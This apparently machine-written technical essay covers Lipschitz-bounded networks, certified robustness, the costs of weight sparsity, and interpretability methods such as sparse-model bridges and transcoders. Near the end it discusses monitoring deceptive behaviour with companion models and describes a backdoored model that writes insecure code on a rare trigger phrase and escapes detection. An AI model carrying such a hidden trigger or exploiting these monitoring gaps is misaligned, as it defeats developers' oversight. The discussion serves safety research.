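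A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. The margin is the winner's lead over the runner-up. If someone moves the input by a distance $r$, the list of scores moves by at most $Lr$. The most damaging way to use that movement is to lower the top score and raise a rival's by $Lr/\sqrt{2}$ each, which shrinks the lead by $\sqrt{2}Lr$. The answer therefore can't change while

$$r < \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

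With a margin of 0.5 and $L = 1$, the certified radius is $0.5/1.414$, or about 0.35. At that distance, the top score could fall by 0.25 and the runner-up's could rise by 0.25, producing a tie. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress how little computation certification takes in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks. The network produces the margin whenever it classifies an image, so a certificate needs no extra runs. An upper bound on $L$ is enough, although a loose one makes the radius smaller than necessary.

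A large margin does not show that a classification is robust unless $L$ is known. Brau and colleagues give an example using ResNet-56, an ordinary network, and a picture from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The margin was 10.2, but a change to the picture of size about 0.07 was enough to reduce the margin to zero, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least $10.2/(\sqrt{2} \times 0.07)$, or about 103. A network with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same picture, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

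Dividing all of ResNet-56's scores by 103 wouldn't help, because it would shrink the margin and the constant by the same factor. The network has to learn wide margins while the limit is applied. One common method subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's score during training, so that this score has to exceed the others by more than that amount. According to *LiST* (2026), fixing the constant at 1 often prevents a network from producing large margins.

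A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but the answer may be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies at a given distance. The network's accuracy under the worst possible changes lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the attacks testers have tried.

### Keeping each layer's constant down

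Designers can limit a weight matrix in several ways. The table shows what each does to a matrix with singular values of 4, 2 and 0.5 when the limit is 1.

| Method | What it does | Singular values afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | Divides the whole matrix by its largest singular value | 1, 0.5, 0.125 |
| Spectral capping | Lowers only the values above the limit | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Spectral hammer | Resets only the largest value | 1, 2, 0.5 |
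| Orthogonal layer | Makes every value equal to 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The first three are forms of weight projection. After an ordinary training step, the program moves the weights back towards the allowed set, much as the weight-sparse training program resets small weights to zero. The hammer can leave other values above the limit, so it doesn't guarantee a bound.

Orthogonal layers preserve the length of every vector, so a stack of them neither magnifies a change nor shrinks the differences that the classifier needs. A penalty during training usually makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal. Other methods keep them exactly orthogonal, either by computing each matrix from unrestricted numbers with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result, or by using training steps that preserve orthogonality.

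In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use the last approach to build image classifiers with a constant of 1. They replace convolutions with a simpler operation that shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, with some moving in each of four directions. They prove that a convolution on a single channel can preserve the length of every input only if it has one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so that it shifts the input and may flip its sign.

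A program can still compute the certificate incorrectly. A common way to estimate the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early underestimates $L$ and overestimates the certified radius. Brau and colleagues describe a certifier whose flaws led it to declare a model robust on 98.42% of handwritten digits, even though attacks within the certified distance succeeded.

Rounding is another problem, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports that rounding errors invalidated certificates from a formally verified program. The paper's own certifier accounts for rounding and loses little certified accuracy on most of the tested tasks, but loses more on CIFAR-10. It could not certify anything useful at 16-bit precision.

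### Why ordinary attention has no global bound

These methods suit networks made of fixed matrices and simple nonlinear functions. In attention, the input also determines how strongly each position affects the others. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

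A simplified version of their argument uses three tokens, each represented by one number: 0, $s$ and $-s$. The attention score between two tokens is the product of their numbers. The first token is 0, so all of its scores are 0, and it attends equally to all three tokens and outputs their average, 0. If its number rises slightly, it starts to favour $s$ over $-s$. The output then changes at a rate of

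$$\frac{2s^2}{3} + \frac{1}{3}$$

This rate is 1 when $s = 1$, about 67 when $s = 10$, and about 6,667 when $s = 100$. With $s = 10$, moving the first token by 0.01 moves the output by 0.67. Since $s$ can be arbitrarily large, the rate has no upper bound.

Restricting the size of the inputs puts a finite bound on attention's sensitivity, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that this bound grows with input size and text length. Kim and colleagues instead replace the product of query and key with a score based on the distance between them, and use the same matrix to compute both. This bounds sensitivity for inputs of any size, though the bound still grows with text length. Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, also makes sensitivity hard to limit because it greatly magnifies differences when a token's numbers are almost identical.

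Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Language complicates the problem further because an attacker replaces whole words instead of slightly changing numbers. The tutorial describes a method that certifies a text classifier against a number of edits to its input, but the most detailed experiments with bounded transformers measure changes in the numbers that represent tokens.

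### Transformers trained under a bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited every weight matrix throughout training. They also had to change the architecture. Each addition to the residual stream can double the bound, even if the layer's own constant is 1, so after 24 additions it could reach about 17 million. The researchers replaced the sum with a weighted average,

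$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,\text{block}(x)$$

where $x$ is the stream and $N$ is the number of layers. This keeps the constant at 1 if the block's constant is 1. They also made attention scores smaller and removed layer normalisation.

Their largest models had 145 million parameters and learned to predict internet text. Accuracy in the table is the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction was correct.

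| Limit on each weight matrix | Bound for the whole network | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary baseline) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8, by spectral capping | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

With the tight bound, the model's loss was 5.05, compared with 3.28 for the baseline, so it typically gave the correct token about one-sixth of the probability that the baseline did. Matching the baseline took four times as much text and a bound of $10^{264}$. That bound is useless for certification because, even with a margin of 10, the certified radius would be far smaller than any change a 32-bit number can represent.

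The network may never magnify a change by as much as the bound of $10^{264}$, because that would require every layer to stretch its input as far as its weights allow, in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation in this model exceeded 160, compared with a maximum of 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case.

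Small activations on ordinary text are only indirect evidence of low sensitivity, because a function can have small outputs and still change steeply between nearby inputs. Attacks would give better evidence, since each successful one gives a lower bound on the true constant, as with ResNet-56. The product over layers gives an upper bound. For the large language model, the range of possible values is enormous.

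Researchers attacked two small image classifiers, each about 45% accurate on CIFAR-10. The upper bound on sensitivity to input changes was 15.2 for one network and 7,618.8 for the other. The network with the lower bound stayed accurate under larger changes. The two also used different training algorithms, so the bound may not account for the whole difference.

The trade-off also depends on the training algorithm. Across 2,400 small training runs, the optimiser Muon, which limits the size of each weight update, gave lower loss at lower bounds than the standard AdamW. A 2-million-parameter transformer trained on Shakespeare with a bound below 2 had a lower loss than a published baseline (1.29 against 1.47), though that baseline may not have been well tuned. The limit also kept training stable, and without it the modified 145-million-parameter model failed to train.

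### Certified accuracy and model size

Hu and colleagues built image classifiers without attention, so these can keep a constant of 1 at much larger sizes. The table shows their accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) and their certified accuracy. Distances are Euclidean, with each colour value between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Parameters | Extra generated images | Certified distance | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
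|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | No | 0.14 | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | No | 0.14 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | Yes | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | 1 billion | No | 0.14 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | No | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These distances are small. A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 colour values, so a change of 0.14 spread evenly over them would alter each by less than one of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file. Turning a square patch 32 pixels wide from black to white is a change of about 55. A certificate for a distance of 1 does not cover such a patch, so defences against patches rely on small receptive fields or masks instead.

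The limit also greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images. The 2-billion-parameter network gets 57.0% of them right, whereas an ordinary ResNet-50 got 80.1% in the tests of patch defences. Accuracy falls much less on CIFAR-10.

Larger Lipschitz-limited networks generally do better. Making a 32-layer network four times as wide gave it 16 times as many parameters. On 400 of ImageNet's classes, its certified accuracy at a distance of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, and its clean accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%. Extra depth helped up to 64 layers but not beyond.

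Making a network larger helps less when training images are scarce. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the 256-million-parameter network had higher certified accuracy than the 64-million one at a distance of 0.14, but lower at 0.42, where it reached 43.3% and the smaller network 45.9%. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to overfitting. With generated images, the same 256-million-parameter design reached 54.9% at 0.42, and the 512-million one 55.8%.

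Extra images can also make up for a smaller network. An earlier design with 86 million parameters, trained with added generated images, certified 40.7% of ImageNet at 0.14, almost as much as the 2-billion-parameter network did without them. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size requires twice as many images.

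The main alternative, randomised smoothing, can certify any classifier by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the input. It needs thousands of runs per image, and its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Adversarial training gives no guarantee and also becomes compute-intensive. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that raising robustness on CIFAR-10 from the best measured 74% to the expected ceiling of about 90% would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with just over $10^{21}$ for the existing model.

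### The universal law of robustness

There is a theoretical reason to expect that low sensitivity needs large networks. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a network with $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples, each a list of $d$ numbers. If the network fits noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow, they prove that its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

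$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how far below the noise level the error falls.

The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The labels contain some noise, meaning that the input doesn't completely determine the label.
- The parameters are not astronomically large, and the network's outputs change smoothly as the parameters change.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of groups that do. Under isoperimetry, a function with a small Lipschitz constant rarely strays far from its average on random inputs. This holds for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, for example.

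The proof is easiest to follow when every label is a random choice between 1 and −1. A function that fits the labels has to output each value on about half of the examples. But isoperimetry keeps a smooth function close to its average almost everywhere, so at least one of the two values must be rare, with a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The chance that one particular function fits all $n$ examples is then at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ meaningfully different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about

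$$e^{\,p - nd/L^2}$$

This is negligible unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so $nd$ is about 47 million. Ignoring constant factors, a network would need about 47 million parameters to fit noisy labels with a Lipschitz constant of around 1. With 470,000 parameters, a hundredth as many, its Lipschitz constant would be at least 10. A network with 60,000 parameters might still be able to fit the labels, but its Lipschitz constant would be at least 28.

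A limit on sensitivity can therefore require a larger network, so it complements scaling. Compressing a large trained network into a small one doesn't avoid this requirement. Neither does setting most of the weights to zero, because the law for sparse networks depends mainly on the number of nonzero weights. A limit on the number of connections may therefore conflict with a limit on sensitivity.

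Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so Bubeck and Sellke also tried a lower effective dimension. With 15 to 150 dimensions for MNIST, the law requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In an earlier experiment, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, well above the 2 billion in the largest network that Hu and colleagues trained. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative. The rise in certified accuracy with network size is consistent with the law but is not a test of it.

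### What the law does not show

The factor of $d$ depends heavily on the assumption about the inputs. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, replaces isoperimetry with a weaker condition that allows more frequent extreme values. The original law survives when the network is not too large relative to the number of examples, but beyond that point the guaranteed minimum drops. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives a version for any inputs of limited size. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the MNIST example then becomes:

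| Assumption about the inputs | Minimum Lipschitz constant | Parameters needed for a constant of about 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ | 47 million |
| Weaker condition, large networks | $n\sqrt{d}/p$ | 1.7 million |
| Any inputs of limited size | $\sqrt{n/p}$ | 60,000 |

Peter shows that the lower minimum in the second row is unavoidable for some kinds of data. The 47 million is therefore required only for data that behave like points on a sphere, and nobody has shown that photographs do.

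The law also does not apply to a network that does not fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early might prevent a network from fitting it, and cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness. For the same reason, the law may have little relevance to a language model that sees most of its training text only once and memorises little of it.

Having enough parameters doesn't make a network robust. Bubeck and Sellke show that about $nd$ parameters are sufficient for some smooth function to fit the data, but their example function stores every training input and outputs its label for nearby inputs. On a high-dimensional sphere, almost every new input is far from all the stored ones, so the function outputs zero and doesn't generalize.

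Training may also fail to find a smooth function when one exists. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) prove that, for many common activation functions, two-layer networks with a random first layer and a trained second layer remain sensitive however many neurons they have. A simplified model of networks in which the first layer is also trained did reach the minimum sensitivity the law allows, if its activation function gave the same output for a number and its negative. So designs with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in robustness, which fits the finding that larger language models are not consistently harder to attack.

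## Why bounds cost compute, and ways to leave the deployed model unbounded

The compute that a bound adds varies widely. Steerling-8B's concept module may add only a small amount, while the ParityTransformer took roughly 8 to 14 times as much compute as a dense model. Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, in both training and use. Some of the extra compute comes from using chips and training methods designed for dense networks, which engineers could in principle change. The rest comes from the bound itself, if it rules out solutions that a dense network would have used.

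### Chips built for dense matrices

Most networks run on graphics processors, which multiply matrices in rectangular tiles. The chip copies a whole tile from its main memory into a small, fast memory, and circuits called tensor cores multiply it in bulk. A tile of 128 by 256 weights has 32,768 entries. If 1 in 1,000 is nonzero, the chip still moves and multiplies all 32,768, even though only about 33 are nonzero.

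The chip can instead fetch the nonzero weights individually and multiply them on its general-purpose cores. On Nvidia's H100, those cores perform about 60 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for the tensor cores. Based on these speeds alone, the general-purpose cores should be faster when fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that they were faster only below 1%, presumably because scattered weights are also slow to fetch.

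Regular patterns of zeros suit the chips better. Recent Nvidia chips can skip half the multiplications if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, which doubles their theoretical peak speed. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains why this is hard to use in training. The groups of four have to run along the rows of the matrix, but the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, uses the matrix with its rows and columns swapped. For example, a 4 × 4 matrix whose first two columns are all nonzero and whose other columns are all zero satisfies the rule, but after the swap its first two rows contain no zeros.

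Grouping the nonzero weights into square blocks also makes sparse layers faster. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) tested layers with 5% of the entries nonzero, alongside a compact dense part. With specially written code, layers with 16 × 16 blocks ran 1.49 times as fast as a dense layer, and layers with 64 × 64 blocks ran 2.33 times as fast. But using blocks loses much of what makes weight-sparse circuits readable. A 16 × 16 block connects each of its 16 inputs to each of its 16 outputs, so a person tracing one neuron would have at least 16 inputs to follow.

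Gao and colleagues doubt that any chip could close the gap completely. Hardware for scattered weights needs wiring that can carry any weight to any arithmetic circuit, and that wiring takes up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic circuits.

### What training adds

A finished sparse network needs only its nonzero weights, but training it takes much more computation and memory. To decide which weights to keep, the program has to calculate how large each one would be after the next update, including those currently at zero. It therefore computes a gradient for every entry, and the AdamW optimiser stores two running averages for each. A matrix with 4 million entries and 4,000 nonzero weights still has 4 million gradients and 8 million averages. Gao and colleagues tried keeping only the most important averages, but the networks learned noticeably worse.

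Many neurons also die during training and stop contributing. The program leaves every neuron at least four connections to prevent this, with limited success. Picking out the largest values at each step also takes significant time. The researchers wrote faster code for this step but didn't redesign their training system around it, so that they could change their experiments quickly. Their estimate is therefore for a research system, and more engineering could lower it.

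| Cause | Affects | Could engineering remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving and multiplying zeros | Training and use | Partly, with code for sparse matrices |
| Gradients and averages for zero weights | Training | Perhaps, by choosing connections less often |
| Starting dense and removing weights slowly | Training | Probably, since some faster schedules reached a similar loss |
| Dead neurons | Training and use | Perhaps, by restarting them |
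| Solutions that need more connections | Training and use | No |

Gao and colleagues don't say how much each cause contributes. Scaling laws for sparse networks allow a rough estimate.

### Loss for a given number of nonzero weights

Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, trained 48 language models and 112 image models at several sizes and levels of sparsity. They found that the loss roughly follows

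$$L = \left(a(1-S)^{b} + c\right)\frac{1}{N^{\alpha}} + \left(\frac{d}{D}\right)^{\beta} + e$$

where $S$ is the share of weights at zero, $N$ the number of nonzero weights and $D$ the amount of training data. The other letters are constants. Sparsity changes only the factor in front of the size term, so it helps small and large networks in the same proportion.

The table shows how large a dense language model has to be to match a sparse one trained on the same data. Sizes are multiples of the sparse model's nonzero parameter count.

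| Weights at zero | Total size of sparse model | Matching dense model, zeros anywhere | Matching dense model, fixed pattern in groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.59 | 1.56 |
| 75% | 4 | 2.16 | 1.62 |
| 87.5% | 8 | 2.63 | – |

Each nonzero weight contributes more to capability in a sparse network than in a dense one, because its position is learned during training. But this benefit grows much more slowly than the network's total size. At 87.5% sparsity, a network is as capable as a dense one a third of its total size, but on ordinary hardware it takes as much compute as a dense one of the full size.

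Suppose the advantage stayed at 2.63 in a network with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. Dense hardware would do 1,000 multiplications for each nonzero weight, whereas the matching dense model would do 2.63, so the sparse network would need about

$$\frac{1000}{2.63} \approx 380$$

times as much compute per token. That is well within the range that Gao and colleagues give, so multiplying by zero could explain most of their estimate. The calculation extends the law far beyond the sparsity it was fitted to, however, and Frantar and colleagues sometimes saw slightly worse results when only 1 weight in 64 was nonzero.

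The hardware also affects when sparsity is worth using. Counting only multiplications by nonzero weights, a half-sparse language model became the best choice for its number of nonzero weights after less than three times the compute-optimal amount of training for a dense model, or about 70 times that amount when multiplications by zero were also counted.

Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, found a simpler rule for networks that start dense and lose weights during training. The final loss depends on the average number of weights over the whole run. A network that ended with 80% of its weights at zero averaged about 40% of its original size, so it matched the loss of a dense network twice its final size. Jin and colleagues could not save compute in practice because their system still multiplied by the zeros. They put the actual compute at up to five times the theoretical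 amount.

This rule can't hold at extreme sparsity. Gao and colleagues' usual schedule keeps an average of about 25% of the weights during training. Under the rule, the network should match a dense one a quarter of its total size, which is about a fourfold overhead. The actual overhead is at least 25 times that, so a network with so few connections must lose capability that a longer dense phase doesn't restore.

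One possible reason is that weight sparsity discourages superposition, in which a network's features overlap. Mack and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a dense MLP of width $d$ can compute with up to about $d^2$ features, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 4 million at a width of 2,048. Computing with that many features requires overlap. Gao and colleagues suspect that a little superposition may be useful even to sparse networks, since some concepts remained spread over several nodes.

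Sparse weights look more useful when training text is scarce. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained 500 models on up to 16 passes through the same text. According to their fitted law, repeating a text can at most match 5.4 times as much fresh text for a dense model, and about 7.9 times as much for a model with half its weights at zero. Loss was lowest at 45–50% sparsity, and extreme sparsity helped less or did harm.

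They report that a model with about 60% of its weights at zero could match the best dense model with an eighth of the training compute. If that figure counts only nonzero weights, as their main compute formula does, the model would need about a third of the compute on dense hardware, which also processes the zeros. Their sparsest models still kept 1 weight in 16, about 60 times the density of Gao and colleagues' sparsest networks.

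### Why mixtures of experts save compute

Mixtures of experts are sparse in a way that suits both the hardware and the task. Tian, Chen and colleagues (*Towards Greater Leverage*, 2025) trained more than 300 models at Ant Group to measure how much compute this sparsity saves. Their mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active on each token, slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, and it used less than a seventh of the compute.

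The router skips whole experts, and the matrices inside the chosen ones are dense, so the tensor cores waste little work. An expert that is idle on one token is also useful on others, whereas a zero weight contributes nothing on any token beyond the information in where the designer's program placed the zeros. But this model stores nearly three times as many parameters as its dense counterpart. Weight sparsity could save memory as well as compute, but only with hardware and code that can exploit it.

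In Tian and colleagues' experiments, the saving from using a mixture of experts grew as fewer experts were active and as the training budget rose. In Frantar and colleagues' law, weight sparsity improved the loss by a factor that didn't depend on model size. This difference helps explain why developers of large models have adopted mixtures of experts but not weight sparsity.

Switching off individual neurons loses most of the hardware advantage, even though the choice still varies with the token. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) trained networks in which more than 99% of MLP activations were zero, with almost no loss of performance. Each MLP had three matrices, and one had to run in full to find the active neurons. If MLPs do 80% of a model's arithmetic, skipping the other two matrices would remove 53% of the total and could make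 the model about 2.1 times as fast. With custom code, the largest measured speedup was about 1.2 times.

Gao and colleagues are interested in combining mixtures of experts with weight sparsity, since a router might let a network have more nonzero weights in total without mixing unrelated computations. But even a much more efficient sparse model would probably perform worse than the best dense ones, so they also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one.

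### A sparse model joined to a dense one

The OpenAI post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes having to train a new model as a downside of the method, accepted because the resulting circuits are so clean. Bridges are meant to bring that benefit to an existing dense model by translating between its residual stream and that of a weight-sparse companion with the same number of layers.

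1. The researchers place a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP. Its encoder multiplies the dense model's stream by a matrix and keeps only the largest results, to predict the sparse model's stream. Its decoder uses another matrix to translate back.
2. They train the sparse model to predict text as usual, and train the bridges to make each translation accurate.
3. They also run hybrids of the two models. One hybrid starts in the dense model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the sparse model, and another goes the other way. Training pushes the predictions of both towards those of the dense model.

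A four-layer model has eight attention and MLP steps, so there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to assign each step to one model or the other. Training uses only the hybrids that switch models once, as an approximation to all 256.

To test whether the companion reveals anything about the dense model, Gao and colleagues picked a channel in the sparse model that seemed to record which type of quotation mark had opened a string. They gave both models a double-quoted string and calculated how much the channel's value would change if the string were single-quoted. For example, if the value were 2 for double quotes and −2 for single quotes, the change would be −4. The channel's row in the bridge gives a direction in the dense model's stream. They multiplied this row by the change and added the result to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply.

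The second test used the fact that Python needs a colon after `while True` but a new line after `return True`. One channel in another bridged model was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which end in a colon. Editing that channel on a `return True` line made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first test. Gao and colleagues take this to mean that they had changed only part of what determines the dense model's prediction.

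Both tests support the claim that the dense model uses the information the researchers edited. They provide less evidence about how it computes that information. Training compares the two models between steps, so the dense model could compute the same result differently inside a single MLP. The researchers also chose the channels by hand, and the dense model had only four layers.

Independent evidence suggests that similar behaviour can come from quite different circuits, so a sparse model doesn't necessarily explain a dense one that gives the same answers. When Draye and colleagues made GPT-2's attention sparse, its performance barely changed, but its new circuits overlapped with the original ones by only about 40–50%. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compared a dense transformer with one that had 75% of its weights at zero, on choosing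 steps in simple proofs. The two shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than chance. They seemed to share many attention heads, but much of that agreement disappeared when the researchers broke ties between equally ranked heads at random. These models lacked bridges, and adding them should bring the circuits closer together.

Given the tests in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, anyone relying on a bridge between a sparse model and a dense one has to make two checks, first of the circuit against the sparse model and then of the sparse model against the dense one.

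### Bridging only one behaviour

A companion that matches a leading model on all text would need the same 100 to 1,000 times more compute. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on text related to an important behaviour, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking. A developer could then use the findings in a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to deploy.

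How much compute this saves depends on how much of the model the behaviour involves. Closing a string takes a few simple steps, but deceiving someone may require knowledge of the subject, the listener and the likely consequences. A companion small enough to save compute might leave some of this out. The developer also has to collect examples of the behaviour in advance, and the deception that matters most could be a kind nobody has seen.

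### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Sparse autoencoders take much less compute because the developer trains them on the dense model's activations rather than reproducing all its abilities from scratch. They describe which features are present at one point in the network but not how the next layer uses them. Barez and colleagues list several other problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change with the random seed used in training.

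A transcoder approximates an MLP's computation by predicting the MLP's output from its input, using a wider layer in which few units are active. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* reports that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the output of every later MLP as well as the current one. Researchers replace the MLPs with these features to build a replacement model, then trace how the features lead to an answer. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the replacement reproduces the original exactly on a given prompt, because extra terms supply whatever the transcoder missed. The match would be exact even if the features were meaningless, as with the residual channel in Steerling-8B.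 The researchers also copy the attention patterns from the original, so the features don't explain why a head attended where it did.

Without those extra terms, agreement is more informative but still limited. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model had the same most likely token as the original 98.7% of the time, but the two models could still compute that token differently.

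*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows a transcoder misrepresenting a small logical network whose true mechanism the researchers knew. The transcoder rewrote a calculation with several steps as a sum of one-step calculations. Similarly, if a language model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, a transcoder might learn a single feature that goes straight from Dallas to Austin, because training favours explanations with few active features.

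Editing the original model can expose the mistake. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced a feature for Texas with one for California and the original model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step on this prompt. Testing every edge of a large graph this way would take far longer, and researchers often interpret circuits that account for much less than the full behaviour. One set of circuits made from autoencoder features had a faithfulness of 0.21, on a scale where 1 normally means that the circuit performs as well as the whole model.

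Transcoders may also fail on unfamiliar text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a possible remedy, which is to train the transcoder to match both the MLP's output and how that output changes when the input changes slightly. This makes the transcoder less likely to diverge from the MLP near the training examples, though it can still diverge far from them.

### What each route can establish

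| Route | What it can establish about the deployed model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying a weight-sparse model | Exactly which connections exist | Which of them matter for a behaviour |
| Bridge to a sparse model | That an edit has the predicted effect on tested prompts | Whether the dense model takes the same steps |
| Bridge for one behaviour | The same, on text like the training examples | Other behaviours, and unfamiliar forms of this one |
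| Sparse autoencoder | That editing a feature changes the output | How the model computed the feature, and what the autoencoder missed |
| Transcoder | That a proposed intermediate step matters on tested prompts | Whether the rest of the proposed route is real |
| Tracing the model's own neurons | That particular neurons affect a behaviour | What neurons with several meanings are doing |

The last route needs no companion model whose faithfulness has to be tested, so Arora and colleagues only had to test whether the original model used the circuits they found.

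None of these routes gives a guarantee like the certificates that cover small changes to an image. Suppose someone has trained a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a particular rare phrase. If the phrase never appears in the training text for a bridge or transcoder, the companion can match the model almost perfectly on that text without reproducing the hidden behaviour. A developer could watch for inputs on which the two models' outputs suddenly diverge, but would have to run the companion alongside the deployed model and would see the divergence only after someone had used the phrase.
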